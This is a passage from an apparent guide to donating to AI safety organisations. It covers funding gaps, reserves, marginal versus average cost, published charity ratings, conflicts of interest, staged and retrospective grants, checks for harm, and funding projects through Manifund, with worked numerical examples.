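Suppose a group plans to spend $4 million next year and wants to end the year with six months' spending ($2 million) in reserve. It has $2.5 million now and expects another $2.8 million, so its room for more funding is $700,000. If it aimed for only three months' reserve, it would have $300,000 more than it needed. A donor should therefore ask what reserve the group is aiming for and which likely grants it has left out of expected income, since leaving out a probable renewal can make a well-funded group appear to have a large gap.

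A good model for the last question comes from outside AI safety. Balsa Research, which Mowshowitz founded, wants to repeal the Jones Act, a law that restricts shipping between American ports. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces its fundraising letter. Balsa usually raises about $100,000 a year. With $250,000 it could carry on mostly as it is and hire a part-time editor, while $650,000 would let it grow about as fast as it thinks realistic. The letter lists the price of each addition: $150,000 for a national security analyst, $150,000 for an economic analyst, $80,000 for a part-time legislative drafter and $40,000 for the editor. The first three total $380,000, nearly all of the $400,000 difference between the two targets. A donor can see that $10,000 would cover a quarter of the editor's cost, and can judge whether Balsa needs an editor.

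Any group can answer the same question by email. "General support" is a reasonable answer from a group with enough cash for two months, but a weak one from a group with enough for two years.

### GiveWell and the Singularity Institute

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, one of the first detailed public assessments of an AI safety group. He decided against recommending the organisation, which is now called MIRI.

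The institute wanted to work out how to give a very powerful AI safe goals. Karnofsky thought that acting on any such theory would be extremely dangerous, because a small mistake could be fatal. He also thought the institute had neglected a safer possibility, "tool" AI, which would work out answers and show them to people without acting on them, much as a map program suggests a route. His other objections were to the organisation itself, which had few impressive endorsements and had done little to test its ideas against outside opinion. He saw little evidence for its belief that its staff were unusually rational.

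Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, accepted much of the criticism of how it was run and described improvements already under way. Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed the argument about tools, saying that a program able to recommend good real-world plans would have to search through and rank possible plans. It would therefore pose many of the same dangers, and somebody would still have to understand those dangers.

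An outsider could check the complaints about endorsements and management, and the institute could act on them, but nobody could settle the argument about tool AI by inspecting the institute. Donors still face both kinds of question, and they can answer only the first from well-kept accounts. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and which Karnofsky then led, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research, and $3.75 million the following year.

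### What Larks's comparisons measured

From 2016 to 2021 a pseudonymous forum author called Larks published a yearly comparison of AI safety charities. Larks read much of the field's research from that year, judged each organisation's output against its budget, and compared its reserves with its spending to see how urgently it needed money. Donors who had no time to read dozens of technical papers could consult Larks's assessment instead.

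The method depended on groups publishing their work. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new research private. Larks had given to MIRI for many years but did not give that year, because too little was public for an outside donor to judge how good the research was.

Comparing output with budget also gives the average cost of past work, as Larks acknowledged, and donors easily mistake this for the marginal cost. Suppose one group produces 20 good papers for $2 million, or $100,000 each, and another produces 10 for $1.5 million, or $150,000 each. The first group has the lower average cost, but it has already hired its best candidates, so another $500,000 would produce only two more papers, at $250,000 each. The second has strong applicants waiting and would produce four more with the same money, at $125,000 each. A donor who chose the group with the lower average cost would pay twice as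 much per additional paper. The figure for reserves in Larks's comparisons partly corrects for this, since a group with plenty of cash can probably already afford its best ideas, but it doesn't show whether a group has strong applicants waiting.

### Quality and need as separate ratings

Mowshowitz keeps these questions apart in his lists by giving each group two ratings, one for his confidence that it is a good choice and one for how much money it needs. The need is "low" if less than about $250,000 could fund the group fully, "medium" up to about $2 million, and "high" if it could use more than that. He published the first list, *The Big Nonprofits Post*, in 2024 and the second in late 2025, and several ratings changed in between.

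| Organisation | Need in 2024 | Need in 2025 | Confidence in 2024 | Confidence in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | High | High | High | High |
| AI Futures Project | Medium | None | High | High |
| Palisade Research | Medium | High | High | High |
| AI Policy Institute | Medium | High | High | High |
| Longview Philanthropy | Medium | None | Low | Low |

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop, is the clearest case of a good group that did not need more money. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI and gave up what appeared to be most of his wealth to keep the right to criticise the company. In 2024 Mowshowitz called the project's application the strongest he had seen that year from a group with which he had no conflict of interest. A year later he was even more confident in the project, but by then private donors and an SFF grant had funded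 it comfortably for the medium term. A donor who relied on the 2024 list in late 2025 would mostly have added to its reserves.

Lightcone Infrastructure runs the LessWrong forum, the Alignment Forum and Lighthaven, an event venue in Berkeley. Lightcone was Mowshowitz's top choice across all categories in 2025. He declared a conflict of interest because his writing appears on LessWrong, he has known the staff for a long time, and he sits on the board of the organisation that used to house Lightcone.

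A donor can partly work around the conflict by looking at why Lightcone lacked money. FTX's bankruptcy estate had sued it, which made fundraising very difficult until they reached an expensive settlement. Open Philanthropy was unwilling to fund Lightcone, although Mowshowitz says its grant advisers had found Lightcone highly effective. Neither reason suggests that funders had looked at the work and found it poor. But this account of the advisers' view also comes from a friend of Lightcone, so a donor who relies on it should look for a second source.

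Mowshowitz was most confident that losing LessWrong or Lighthaven would be a serious mistake. That is a judgement about Lightcone's work as a whole, but an additional donation may pay for something different. He put the cost at about $3 million a year, partly covered by income from the venue, and thought Lightcone could use more than ten times as much. Some of the extra would pay off the mortgage or buy neighbouring buildings. A donor who values LessWrong might not want to fund a building next to Lighthaven, and should ask whether the forums' costs are already covered. The donor should also ask whether a gift would help pay for Lightcone Commons, which Lightcone now runs as well. The grants that pass through that platform are for many organisations, so their size shows little about Lightcone's own finances.

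Mowshowitz was confident that the Institute for Law & AI deserved some funding, but he rated his confidence low because he did not know how much it should grow. A reader who saw only the rating might think he doubted its existing work.

The lists have other limits. Mowshowitz relied heavily on rules of thumb because he had little time, and for some policy groups he used private information that readers cannot check. He leaves out groups he considers poor choices without naming them, and removes any that ask, so readers cannot tell why a group is missing. Some entries are also inconsistent. In 2025 he rated the Existential Risk Observatory medium confidence, but wrote beneath the rating that he had lowered it to low.

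There is no full list for 2026, because Mowshowitz wrote on 1 December that he had not had time to update it and would offer a shorter account of his top picks. The table shows how much a group's need for funding can change in a year, and in 2026 the field's funding roughly tripled. The 2025 list is still useful for finding groups and learning what a well-informed person thought of their work, but a donor has to check whether they still need money.

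### A donor who did the reviews alone

*Where I Am Donating in 2025* (Dickens, 2025) shows how a careful individual can assess organisations. Michael Dickens looked for grantmakers to follow, trusted none of them enough, and reviewed the organisations himself. He had done the same a year earlier, spending an hour or two on each one. He wanted a global ban on developing superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe, which ruled out most technical research before he had compared any budgets.

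Dickens planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which organises protests and letter-writing campaigns. He thought it was the only American group running letter-writing campaigns on AI legislation and, apart from Stop AI, the only one holding protests. Stop AI's more disruptive tactics worried him. PauseAI US was also small and had no support from grantmakers. These reasons are much more about what another donation would do than about what PauseAI US had already achieved, which Dickens found hard to judge. Its protests had not yet had any large visible effect.

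Dickens reviewed research on protests and became fairly confident that peaceful ones help, but the good studies covered nationwide movements, and he found no good evidence on small protests like PauseAI's. He expected most of the benefit to come from the small chance that the protests would grow much larger. A donor who thinks that chance is negligible should value the gift mainly for the letter-writing.

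Dickens applied the same reasoning to a group he had already funded. He had given $10,000 to the AI Safety and Governance Fund to test which messages about AI risk persuade people, and he still liked that project. But he was less sure about the fund's new plans and about how much further message testing would add, so he did not give again.

His case for MIRI is less convincing. He gave it a "stable preference bonus" because it had been one of his favourites in 2015 and still was. But MIRI was a research institute in 2015, and by 2025 it had moved mostly into advocacy and dissolved the team doing its older kind of mathematical work. His long-standing preference is therefore weak evidence about the current programme, though it may be good evidence about the priorities of MIRI's leaders.

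Dickens's favourites also included Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI abilities to policymakers. Palisade did not answer his emails about its finances, so he inferred that it could use more money because SFF had listed it as a further opportunity. Mowshowitz, who helped to choose SFF's grants that year, also rated Palisade's need as high. Both judgements may be based on the same grant round, so they may not be independent evidence that Palisade needed money.

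### After a very large grant

Redwood became much better known in 2026, when its chief scientist helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, but it also received its largest grant that year. The work that makes a group well known tends to attract funders too, yet donors often take fame as a sign that a group needs money.

Redwood's grant is at least $35 million a year, so a $10,000 gift adds about 0.03%, or two and a half hours of funding. That percentage alone doesn't make the gift a poor one, since the next dollar may still do about as much good as the last, as Todd argued. The way Coefficient arrived at the sum is a stronger reason for doubt, because its grantmakers encourage their strongest grantees to propose bigger plans, including larger budgets for computing and salaries. A donor would have to find a use for the money that Redwood and Coefficient had both missed or both rejected.

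Epoch AI is in a similar position. Coefficient is giving it $68 million over three years, more than twice what it gave in the previous four, so Coefficient's annual support has risen at least 2.7-fold. Epoch is using the money to roughly triple its capacity, with more data work and new programmes on the economics of AI. For a while, finding and managing new staff will probably limit Epoch more than money does.

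A published rating can quickly become misleading. In late 2025 Mowshowitz described FAR.AI, a research group, as still short of money and rated its need as high. A few weeks later, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced commitments that funders had made during 2025. With the money, FAR.AI would grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a team on technical questions in AI governance, support at least 20 fellows a year and add a third annual workshop. Mowshowitz may have been right about the group's finances when he investigated them, but a donor who acted on his rating in December was probably too late to meet that need.

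The announcement lists five principal supporters, including Coefficient, SFF and Schmidt Sciences, but doesn't say how much each contributed or which years the money covers, which are the facts a donor most needs. If the $30 million covers three years, that is $10 million a year, and a $10,000 donation adds 0.1%. If FAR.AI plans to spend it all in one year, the donation adds about 0.03%, but the group will soon need to raise money again.

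A $10,000 gift can matter to a well-funded group if it pays for something the group's large grants cannot. Someone at Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Dickens that the group's best opportunities depend on small donors. The law caps what each person may give to its political action committee, so the committee needs many contributors however rich the rest of the organisation is. A research group might have a small, urgent expense that it cannot pay from a grant restricted to one programme. The donor should ask why unrestricted money cannot cover the expense, since a group with a $35 million budget can usually find $10,000.

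Large grants also run out. METR received major funding in 2024 and was raising money again by late 2025. A donor who thinks Redwood is the best group in the field can give elsewhere now and reconsider Redwood in 2028, when its current grant should be nearly spent.

### Should a donor judge only by the next dollar?

Mowshowitz objects to asking only what one more dollar will do, because it rewards groups for endangering their best work. Suppose a group has $1 million. Its main project costs $1 million and does ten times as much good per dollar as a typical grant. Its side project costs $500,000 and does twice as much good per dollar as a typical grant. If the group pays for the main project first and asks donors to fund the side project, each donated dollar does twice as much good as a typical grant. If it pays for the side project first and asks donors to cover the $500,000 now missing from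 the main project, each donated dollar seems to do ten times as much. Donors who compare only these figures will favour a group that funds its side project first.

But the value of a gift depends on what the group would actually do without it. A sensible director who failed to raise the $500,000 would cancel the side project and keep the main one, so the gift is worth two per dollar in both cases and the group gains nothing by announcing an emergency. A donor can learn what a gift would really fund by asking what the group would cut if its total income were 10% lower, instead of asking which project is short of money.

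This answer fails when the group cannot undo its choice. It may already have hired people and signed a lease for the side project, so the main project really will close without more money. The next dollar is then worth ten, but giving it also teaches other groups that the tactic works. A funder that makes hundreds of grants a year should sometimes refuse, or insist on changes, because applicants study its decisions. One person with $5,000 has almost no such influence, but thousands of donors following the same advice have it together. Mowshowitz therefore wants donors to use decision theory and choose as if they were setting a policy, and he describes donors who insist on being the last resort as defectors. A fair policy would help groups in trouble through bad luck and give less to those that created their own emergency.

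Mowshowitz also considers the margin in his own lists, where he rates need as well as quality. In 2025 he told readers that the AI Futures Project was comfortably funded, but he still recommended it. He called it a very strong case for rewarding good work after the fact, because Kokotajlo had given up so much to be able to speak out. This goes beyond marginal reasoning, since he wants people to be able to expect support if they do something valuable. That expectation might sway the next employee who is thinking of speaking out, but one $10,000 gift will matter little to someone risking millions of dollars in shares, so a tradition of such rewards would need much larger donors.

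He is more persuasive about financial security. Groups that constantly worry about money waste time on fundraising and avoid ambitious plans, so he thinks donors should not fear giving a little more than a group needs. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, similarly argues that underfunding gives campaign groups a "scarcity mindset" that stops them from acting when they could. Gates founded one such group, and the organisations wrote most of the summaries in the post, so donors should check individual claims of need. But the effect is plausible, and a donor who asks only what the next $10,000 will buy could miss it, because the money may not buy anything at first.

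A gift of a given size provides more security to a small group than to a large one. A $75,000 donation adds three months to the reserves of a team that spends $300,000 a year, and about 19 hours to Redwood's.

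## How to assess a new organisation that has no track record

A group founded last month has no tax returns or annual reports for a donor to look up. The donor has to rely on the founders' previous work, the opinions of people who know the subject, the group's plan for the money, and perhaps a first result. A short piece of work that somebody else has checked is usually better evidence than a confident proposal or a famous former employer, though these are easier to notice.

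### What can stand in for a track record

By April 2026, Lyptus Research, a small group in Sydney, had a study that funders could assess. Its founder, Sean Peters, had been a software engineer for 12 years in fields such as radio astronomy and cancer research. The group's funding appeal, *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*, describes using $73,000 from two grants to measure how well AI models can hack, compared with 10 security professionals. The study extended a method developed at METR. Joel Becker, who works at METR and also makes grants from a budget that donors provide through Manifund, could therefore ask his colleagues about it and learn things that Peters's CV could not show. They found the estimates of how long each task takes a person reasonable, and the write-up did not overclaim. But Becker's best guess was that the newest models would solve every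 task, which would make the tasks too easy to measure those models' full ability.

References are most useful when they come from someone who can judge the particular work. *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* describes a $167,480 grant to four people who wanted to improve a method of detecting dishonesty in AI models. None had an established research record, and Thomas Larsen, who assessed the application, doubted that the approach could lead to a full solution. But strong references made him "a lot more excited". One came from Colin Burns, who could tell whether the team understood his paper, which they were building on.

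Most founders can find somebody to praise them, so a warm reference alone is weak evidence. Suppose 30% of the new groups a donor looks at are good, and that 90% of the good ones and 60% of the weak ones can supply a warm reference. A group with one then has a 39% chance of being good. A result that survives an expert's check is stronger evidence. If 80% of the good groups and 25% of the weak ones can produce one, the chance rises to 58%. A donor can learn more from a referee by asking what went wrong on the founder's last project, or whether the referee would hire the founder.

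A founder's earlier work is better evidence of whether the founder can finish things than of whether the new idea is right. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $200,000 to the three founders of Manifold Markets, a forecasting site. Linchuan Zhang, who recommended the grant, was at the time betting on three strong engineers who worked well together rather than on the product. More than a year later, Zhang thought the team had proved its skill but was still unsure that this was the best use of its time. If a founder comes from a successful organisation, donors should also find out what the founder personally did there. When the Long-Term Future Fund's managers left in 2026, they closed the fund instead of passing on its name. *Closing the LTFF* gives the reason, which is that the fund's record mostly reflected particular people's judgement.

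A budget is weaker evidence of ability, but it lets a donor see later what the money bought. Gavin Leech asked for $8,000 to produce a basic survey of AI safety research in 2024, or $17,000 for a fuller version. *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson, 2025) reports that two Manifund grantmakers quickly covered the basic version, and other donors brought the total to $26,000. Leech published the survey but not the formal report for policymakers planned for the fuller version. The leftover money went towards the next year's edition. Because Leech had priced the two versions separately, donors could tell what was missing.

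Donors can also check that the items in a budget add up to its total. When Becker urged Peters to ask for more, Peters drafted budgets of $300,000 and $600,000 within a day. The items in the larger budget add up to only $560,000. Haste is the most likely explanation, but a donor should still ask about the $40,000 difference.

A milestone protects a donor less if the group can redirect its other money. Caleb Parikh of the Long-Term Future Fund treated a $72,827 grant for a workshop run by the company Conjecture as about a quarter as cost-effective as it might have been. This was partly because Conjecture might have paid for the workshop anyway and could now spend its own money on something Parikh valued less, and partly because of concern about the judgement of Conjecture's chief executive.

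Finally, the donor should ask what happens if no more money comes. Lyptus overspent, and its appeal for two months of bridge funding included $20,000 in back pay for Peters. Becker covered it, but without him the group would have had three staff and no money. A founder with a good plan can say which results the group would publish, who would look after the data and what job they would go back to, not just that they hope to raise more.

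### One decision: $7,200 for Rob Long

In 2023 the philosopher Rob Long asked for $12,000, five weeks' pay, to study whether AI systems could be conscious. In his application, *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, he promised to write a research strategy, get feedback on it, and spend more time on experiments. He had a doctorate from New York University under the philosopher David Chalmers, had led a research group on digital minds at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and had just released a report on AI consciousness. The application listed no finished experimental study. The risks he named were family or health problems, other work taking over, and badly chosen goals.

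Becker paid for most of it because of a conversation earlier that year. Long had told him that conscious AI might not be far off and that he had ideas for experiments requiring access to the most advanced models. Long knew people at the companies that built them but was unsure whether to bother them for a desk and access. Becker thought this was "preposterous" and that Long should be asking whether to start a research group.

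Becker based the amount on Long's timetable. Long was writing two papers, answering journalists and podcasters, and looking for jobs and funding. Becker wanted to replace the media work and the job search, which took about 20 hours a week. Over five weeks that made 100 hours, which he rounded up to 120 to allow for expenses and a possible underestimate. At $60 an hour, the grant came to $7,200, about a seventh of the $50,000 Becker had started with as a grantmaker. He left the $12,000 target open for others, and five more gifts, the smallest $50, brought the total to $12,020.

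Becker published his doubts along with the grant. He and Long had been housemates. Long did not need the money "in some sense", and Becker could influence only part of Long's time. Becker also described himself as "extremely out-of-my-depth" on the science and had to trust Long not to make bad decisions.

The value of the grant depends most on whether Long needed the money. Each extra hour of research cost $72 if all 100 hours would otherwise have gone on interviews and job applications, but $144 if Long would have found half of those hours for research anyway. Becker accepted this uncertainty partly because he thought people should be paid for important work.

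Long later reported that the grant was "absolutely clutch" and that he had finished one of the two papers, written with the AI researcher Ethan Perez. His short update does not mention the strategy document. The paper was already under way when the money came, so its completion cannot show how much the grant added. The fact that Long later founded an organisation cannot show this either.

The Long-Term Future Fund had also backed Long, approving $10,840 for a workshop on AI consciousness. Parikh cited Long's doctorate, his experience of running workshops and the shortage of people working on the question. Because the two funders relied on much the same credentials, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be. A reader of the fund's write-up asked what the consciousness of current models had to do with the risk of extinction. A donor could not settle that question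 by checking Long's references, and might trust him completely but still think the subject was the wrong one.

### Credentials, polished writing and unfamiliar people

Long's doctorate was good evidence that he understood theories of consciousness, but much weaker evidence that he could run experiments or, later, manage staff. Donors who cannot judge the work themselves easily mistake knowledge of a subject for these other abilities. It helps to list the two or three abilities the project requires and look for separate evidence of each.

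Good writing used to be a modest sign that an applicant had thought the project through, but it is a weaker sign now that AI models can write the application. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) examined proposals to the US National Institutes of Health and National Science Foundation. Proposals with more AI involvement were more like work that had already won funding, even among proposals by the same scientist, according to Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding*. A donor who likes a proposal because it resembles past successes may be responding to what AI contributed. British charity researchers similarly note in IVAR's *AI and the future of funding applications* that AI-written text no longer necessarily reflects what the applicant knows or can deliver.

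A 20-minute call is a better test of a new organisation than a ban on AI-written applications or a review of past work. The donor can ask why the founders rejected the obvious alternative, what result would make them give up, and which part of the plan they trust least. People who have done the thinking can usually answer, however they wrote the application. In July 2025 the NIH made applications ineligible if AI had substantially developed them. James Wilsdon and a co-author called such bans "impossible to enforce" and urged funders to look instead at researchers and their past work, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'*. That suits established scientists but does little for a group with no past work. A ban would also hurt able founders who write poorly in English.

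AI can also do much of the work on a first project, and Becker told Lyptus to use more of it. A working prototype is therefore weaker evidence of a team's coding skill than it used to be. The donor should ask how the founders checked the AI's output and what mistakes they found.

References and private conversations favour applicants who already have connections. Manifund (2026) acknowledges that any grantmaker's view is limited by their network, location and expertise. A donor who funds only people a friend can vouch for will miss good applicants who don't know such a friend, however carefully the friend checks. Peters lived far from the field's main centres in San Francisco and London and came from other kinds of engineering, but METR's staff could judge his work because it extended a method METR had published. A donor who finds an unknown applicant can similarly send the applicant's work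 to the person whose research it builds on.

### Conflicts of interest

Becker knew about Long's plans because they had shared a house for a couple of months, which might also have biased him. Most conflict-of-interest rules in the field try to limit such bias without losing the information that personal connections provide.

Wise (2023) suggests in *COI policies for grantmakers* that grantmakers should disclose that an applicant is a friend or housemate but need not withdraw from the decision. Those with closer ties can tell their colleagues what they know and leave the vote to them. One programme that Wise quotes lets people propose grants to friends, co-workers and even themselves, subject to closer checks, but not to romantic partners. The Long-Term Future Fund's draft policy, *Request for Feedback*, required members to disclose some conflicts to each other and some to the public with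 the grant, while some conflicts ruled the grant out. The fund kept the list of disqualifying conflicts short because it expected to give a good deal of its money to people its members already knew.

Manifund publishes its grantmakers' reasons and can veto any grant. It holds projects to a stricter standard if the grantmaker is involved in them, and it generally does not let grantmakers pay their own salaries.

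Board seats are harder to classify. A commenter on Wise's post argued that funders often put someone on a grantee's board to keep an eye on the money. Jeff Kaufman replied that this is fine when the funder arranges it, but not when a charity applying to a fund for the first time already has a board member who works there. Wise also says that grantmakers should not date people they have funded, and that if a relationship does develop, somebody else should decide on future grants so that nobody feels they must stay in it to protect their income.

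Disclosing a friendship with an applicant warns readers but doesn't correct the grantmaker's judgement. A small donor who wants to fund a friend has no colleague to hand the decision to. As the nearest substitute, the donor can show the proposal to someone who has never met the friend and ask how much they would give, without revealing the planned amount. If the two amounts differ greatly, the donor may know something the other person doesn't. If the donor can't say what that is, the difference probably comes from the friendship.

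None of these rules deals with people's subtler preference for work that extends their own. Becker had good reason to think well of a study based on METR's method, and he was unusually well placed to judge it. But someone who doubts the method should give his enthusiasm slightly less weight.

### Checking for harm

If a project is a mistake, a capable team can do more damage than a weak one. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes screening out grants that carry a serious risk of such damage.

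For technical work, the donor should ask who would use the result first and for what. Harder hacking tasks, for example, would help evaluators see how dangerous a model is, but a developer could also train a model on them. The founders should know what they would publish, who would see the rest, and who outside the group would help them decide. If AI companies would pay for the same work because it makes their products more capable, a donation may speed up AI development without making anyone safer.

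Advice from experienced people is a useful safeguard in policy work. The Long-Term Future Fund approved $98,000 for Jeffrey Ladish to start Palisade Research. Parikh was generally sceptical of people who go into policy without having done similar work where less was at stake, but it reassured him that Ladish took the risks seriously and was making his plans with experienced policy professionals. A donor can ask any new advocacy group which experienced people have read its plan and what changes they recommended.

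Funders can also use fear of harm as an excuse to reject a project. *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* collects complaints from applicants who had heard that their projects carried "high downside risks" that the fund could not specify, or that an anonymous person had vetoed them. The funder may have had good reasons to keep quiet, but applicants cannot fix a problem if nobody tells them what it is. An objection is useful when the funder explains who would do what as a result of the project, how likely that is and whether anyone could undo it.

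Donors should also guard against the unilateralist's curse, the danger that a harmful project goes ahead because one donor out of many misjudges it. A donor's money decides whether a project happens only if everyone else has declined to fund it, so the donor should imagine that the others have declined and consider what they might have seen. It is better still to ask other funders whether they rejected the project, and why. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* reports that other funders often don't think to ask this about the Long-Term Future Fund's decisions.

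The reason for a refusal matters much more than the number of refusals. Suppose 5% of proposals are harmful, and funders turn down 90% of the harmful ones and 60% of the harmless ones, mostly for ordinary reasons such as cost. After three independent refusals, the chance that a proposal is harmful is 15%. Suppose also that an informed funder would raise a specific warning about 70% of harmful proposals and 5% of harmless ones. One such warning alone raises the chance from 5% to 42%. A donor who hears such a warning should not give unless the founders have a convincing answer, preferably one that satisfies the person who raised it.

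### A staged grant: $10,000, then $40,000 or a stop

A donor who is still unsure can pay for a small piece of work before deciding on the rest. For example, one donor with $50,000 for a new group, or ten donors with that much between them, could give $10,000 for two months of work and require the group to publish a written result at the end. If the result is good, they give the group the other $40,000. If not, they give it to something else.

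At Long's rate of $60 an hour, $10,000 buys about 167 hours of work, or one person working half-time for two months. That is enough to repeat a published experiment or test a method on a few models, but not to support a team. Lyptus budgeted $50,000 to employ three people for two months.

Donors should agree on the test before they pay, and it should be specific enough to prevent arguments later about whether the group passed. For example, "Run the method on three open models, publish the code and have a named outside researcher repeat the main result" is a better test than "Make progress on detecting deception". A clear negative result should count as a pass if the group did the work well, because it is useful to learn for $10,000 that an idea fails. If only positive results will bring in a further $40,000, founders also have a reason to produce them.

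To see when staging is worthwhile, suppose a dollar given to a good group does twice as much good as a dollar given to the donors' best alternative, and a dollar given to a weak group does 0.3 times as much good as the alternative. As before, 80% of good groups and 25% of weak ones pass the test. The table shows the expected value of the $50,000, on a scale where giving all of it to the alternative is worth $50,000.

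| Chance that the group is good | All $50,000 at once | $10,000, then $40,000 or a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $32,000 | $47,200 |
| 30% | $40,500 | $52,800 |
| 60% | $66,000 | $69,600 |
| 80% | $83,000 | $80,800 |

If the chance that the new group is good is below about 25%, the donors should give to the alternative and skip the trial. Between 25% and 72%, staging the grant is best. Above 72%, staging does more harm than good, because one in five good groups fails the test through bad luck and loses its funding.

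The table leaves out the burden on the group of writing a report, waiting for a decision and worrying about rent. If that burden is equivalent to $5,000, staging is worthwhile only between 34% and 55%. Donors can reduce it by setting aside the $40,000, promising a decision within a week, and adding two weeks' pay to the first payment so that nobody has to stop work while waiting.

Paying a grant in stages limits the money a donor can lose on a weak group, but not the harm a project can do. For example, a reckless campaigner can offend a legislator in the first two weeks.

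Grantmakers often fund in stages without planning to. Lyptus received $32,000, then $41,000, then $150,000 after it published its study. Peters reports in *What this grant produced* that another line of research from the first two grants came to nothing. Alexander Turner received three grants of about $30,000 each and later one of $220,000, although Oliver Habryka of the Long-Term Future Fund had never found his research direction very promising. Turner kept producing better work than Habryka expected, and Habryka thought this was worth rewarding because it showed that he had been at least partly wrong.

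### Unconditional and retrospective grants

Becker came to think Lyptus had been through too many funding rounds. He complained that the extra rounds wasted his and Peters's time, and that Peters kept asking for too little money because Peters wanted clearer plans and deeper proofs of concept than Becker needed.

Mowshowitz takes this argument much further. He thinks people who must keep justifying themselves to funders drift towards work that funders can easily judge. He would prefer donors to find individuals who should clearly be left alone and give them money without conditions. His own blog exists because anonymous donors did this for him, and he says they never try to influence his decisions. He is therefore well placed to describe the benefits, but he is also one of the successes, and people who received such money and did little with it are less likely to write about it.

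Mowshowitz disagrees with staging less than he seems to, because he recommends unconditional support for people the donor is already confident in, which corresponds to the bottom row of the table. A donor who has worked with a founder for five years may be 80% sure, but one who has read a proposal and had one call should rarely be above 50%.

Retrospective funding, which he wanted for the AI Futures Project, rewards work after it is done, so the donor does not have to guess whether the project will succeed. The $20,000 in back pay for Peters was partly a payment of this kind, and in 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $27,000 for past work managing the training programme MATS. The drawback is that a founder cannot pay this month's rent with a 20% chance of $50,000 next year, even though that chance has an expected value of $10,000.

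Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* proposes impact markets as a way round this. An early backer pays for the work and receives some or all of the reward if a later funder thinks it went well. In its example, a backer who only wanted to break even could advance the founder up to $10,000. This works only if backers trust later funders to pay. It can also encourage backers to gamble on dangerous projects, since they gain if the project turns out well and lose only their stake if it does damage. Later funders would therefore have to consider what could have gone wrong as well as what happened.

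A retrospective gift requires little research from a small donor, because someone who has used a free tool or learned from a survey already knows that it was useful. A $500 thank-you may also help the author continue the work.

### How much checking a gift justifies

Mowshowitz advises people giving large sums, by their own standards, to do research in proportion, and people giving small sums not to let research stop them from giving. As a rough example, suppose checking has a 20% chance of changing the donor's mind, and the new choice does 50% more good. Checking is then worth 10% of the gift. For a donor who values an hour at $50, that is worth at most 1 hour for a $500 gift, 10 hours for $5,000 and 100 hours for $50,000. The sensible amount is well below these limits, because donors usually learn more in the first hour than in the tenth.

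| Gift | Reasonable time | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 20–30 minutes | Read the proposal, look up the founder's earlier work and think about possible harm |
| $5,000 | 3–5 hours | Also read or try the first piece of work, contact one referee the founder did not suggest, and ask who has declined and why |
| $50,000 | 20–40 hours | Also talk to the founders and several referees, pay a specialist to examine the work, and consider staging the grant |

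Assessing a new organisation also takes up its founders' time. If 20 donors planning to give $500 each all ask for an hour's call, the founders spend 20 hours raising $10,000. At $60 an hour, that time is worth 12% of the money raised. The donors could instead choose one person to make the call and share the notes.

AI can do some of the reading. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026), by an employee of the forecasting company FutureSearch, describes using software the company sells to assess 18 open proposals with and without a gift. The software read an average of 39 web pages per proposal. For one researcher's new approach to AI safety, it estimated the chance that a recognised safety group would adopt the results by the end of 2028 at 21% with no gift and 34% with the full $200,000. The paper warns that the software can miss red flags that barely affect the forecast. The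 software also does not contact applicants, so it cannot replace a call to a referee.

These limits don't apply to the check for harm, because $500 lets a whole project go ahead if it is the last money the project needs. A donor who sees a plausible way for the project to do serious damage, and has no time to look into the risk, should give the money to something else.

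## Funding a specific project through an open platform

A donor with $500 to give and half an hour to check a project still needs a way to find one. On Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, anyone can post a proposal, and anyone can read it along with the offers so far and the donors' reasons for them. The site lists gifts of $50 alongside gifts of $200,000.

### One project from proposal to payment

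AI Digest publishes interactive explainers and demonstrations of AI, including the Agent Village, where visitors can watch AI agents work on open-ended tasks. Sage, the software team that makes AI Digest, raised money on Manifund in 2025.

Every project on Manifund starts with a public proposal. The founder describes the aim, team and budget, and states the minimum needed to start and the amount they would ideally raise. Donors then make offers, often with a comment. If the offers don't reach the minimum by the founder's deadline, the money stays in the donors' Manifund accounts, and they can give it to something else.

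Almost all of AI Digest's money came from regrantors, people who give away a budget provided by other donors. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists their grants. In June 2025, Thomas Larsen and Chen gave $10,000 each, and Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, gave $5,000. Joel Becker gave $20,000 in July, $20,000 in two parts in October and $32,000 in December. The regrantors gave $97,000 in total, and everyone else gave about $1,000.

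According to their comments, Nanda wanted an improved version of an explainer on how fast AI is advancing, and Becker wanted to see AI systems tested outside the tidy tasks of ordinary benchmarks. Larsen thought there was a good chance he would give more, but the later regrants all came from Becker, which is a reason for founders not to count on such remarks when they budget.

Manifund has to approve a project before it pays out. Approval means that Manifund is willing to pass on the money as a charity, not that it thinks the project is the best use of a donor's $500. Chen approved AI Digest and announced his own contribution in the same comment. Nothing suggests that this did any harm, but a donor shouldn't count the approval and the gift as two separate opinions.

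The money passes through Manifold for Charity, the registered 501(c)(3) that runs the site and acts as the project's fiscal sponsor. Manifund gets the grant agreement signed and makes the bank transfer, which is more work than it sounds. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, ran his own grants programme in 2021 and concluded that "sending money is terrible". He had Manifund handle the payments in later rounds.

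After that, founders report in public on the project's page, some more fully than others. Peters described a line of research that had failed, while Long's short update left out one of the documents he had promised. A small donor who gets no report has little leverage beyond asking for one in the comments, where the founder's next backers may see the question.

### The fee and the tax deduction

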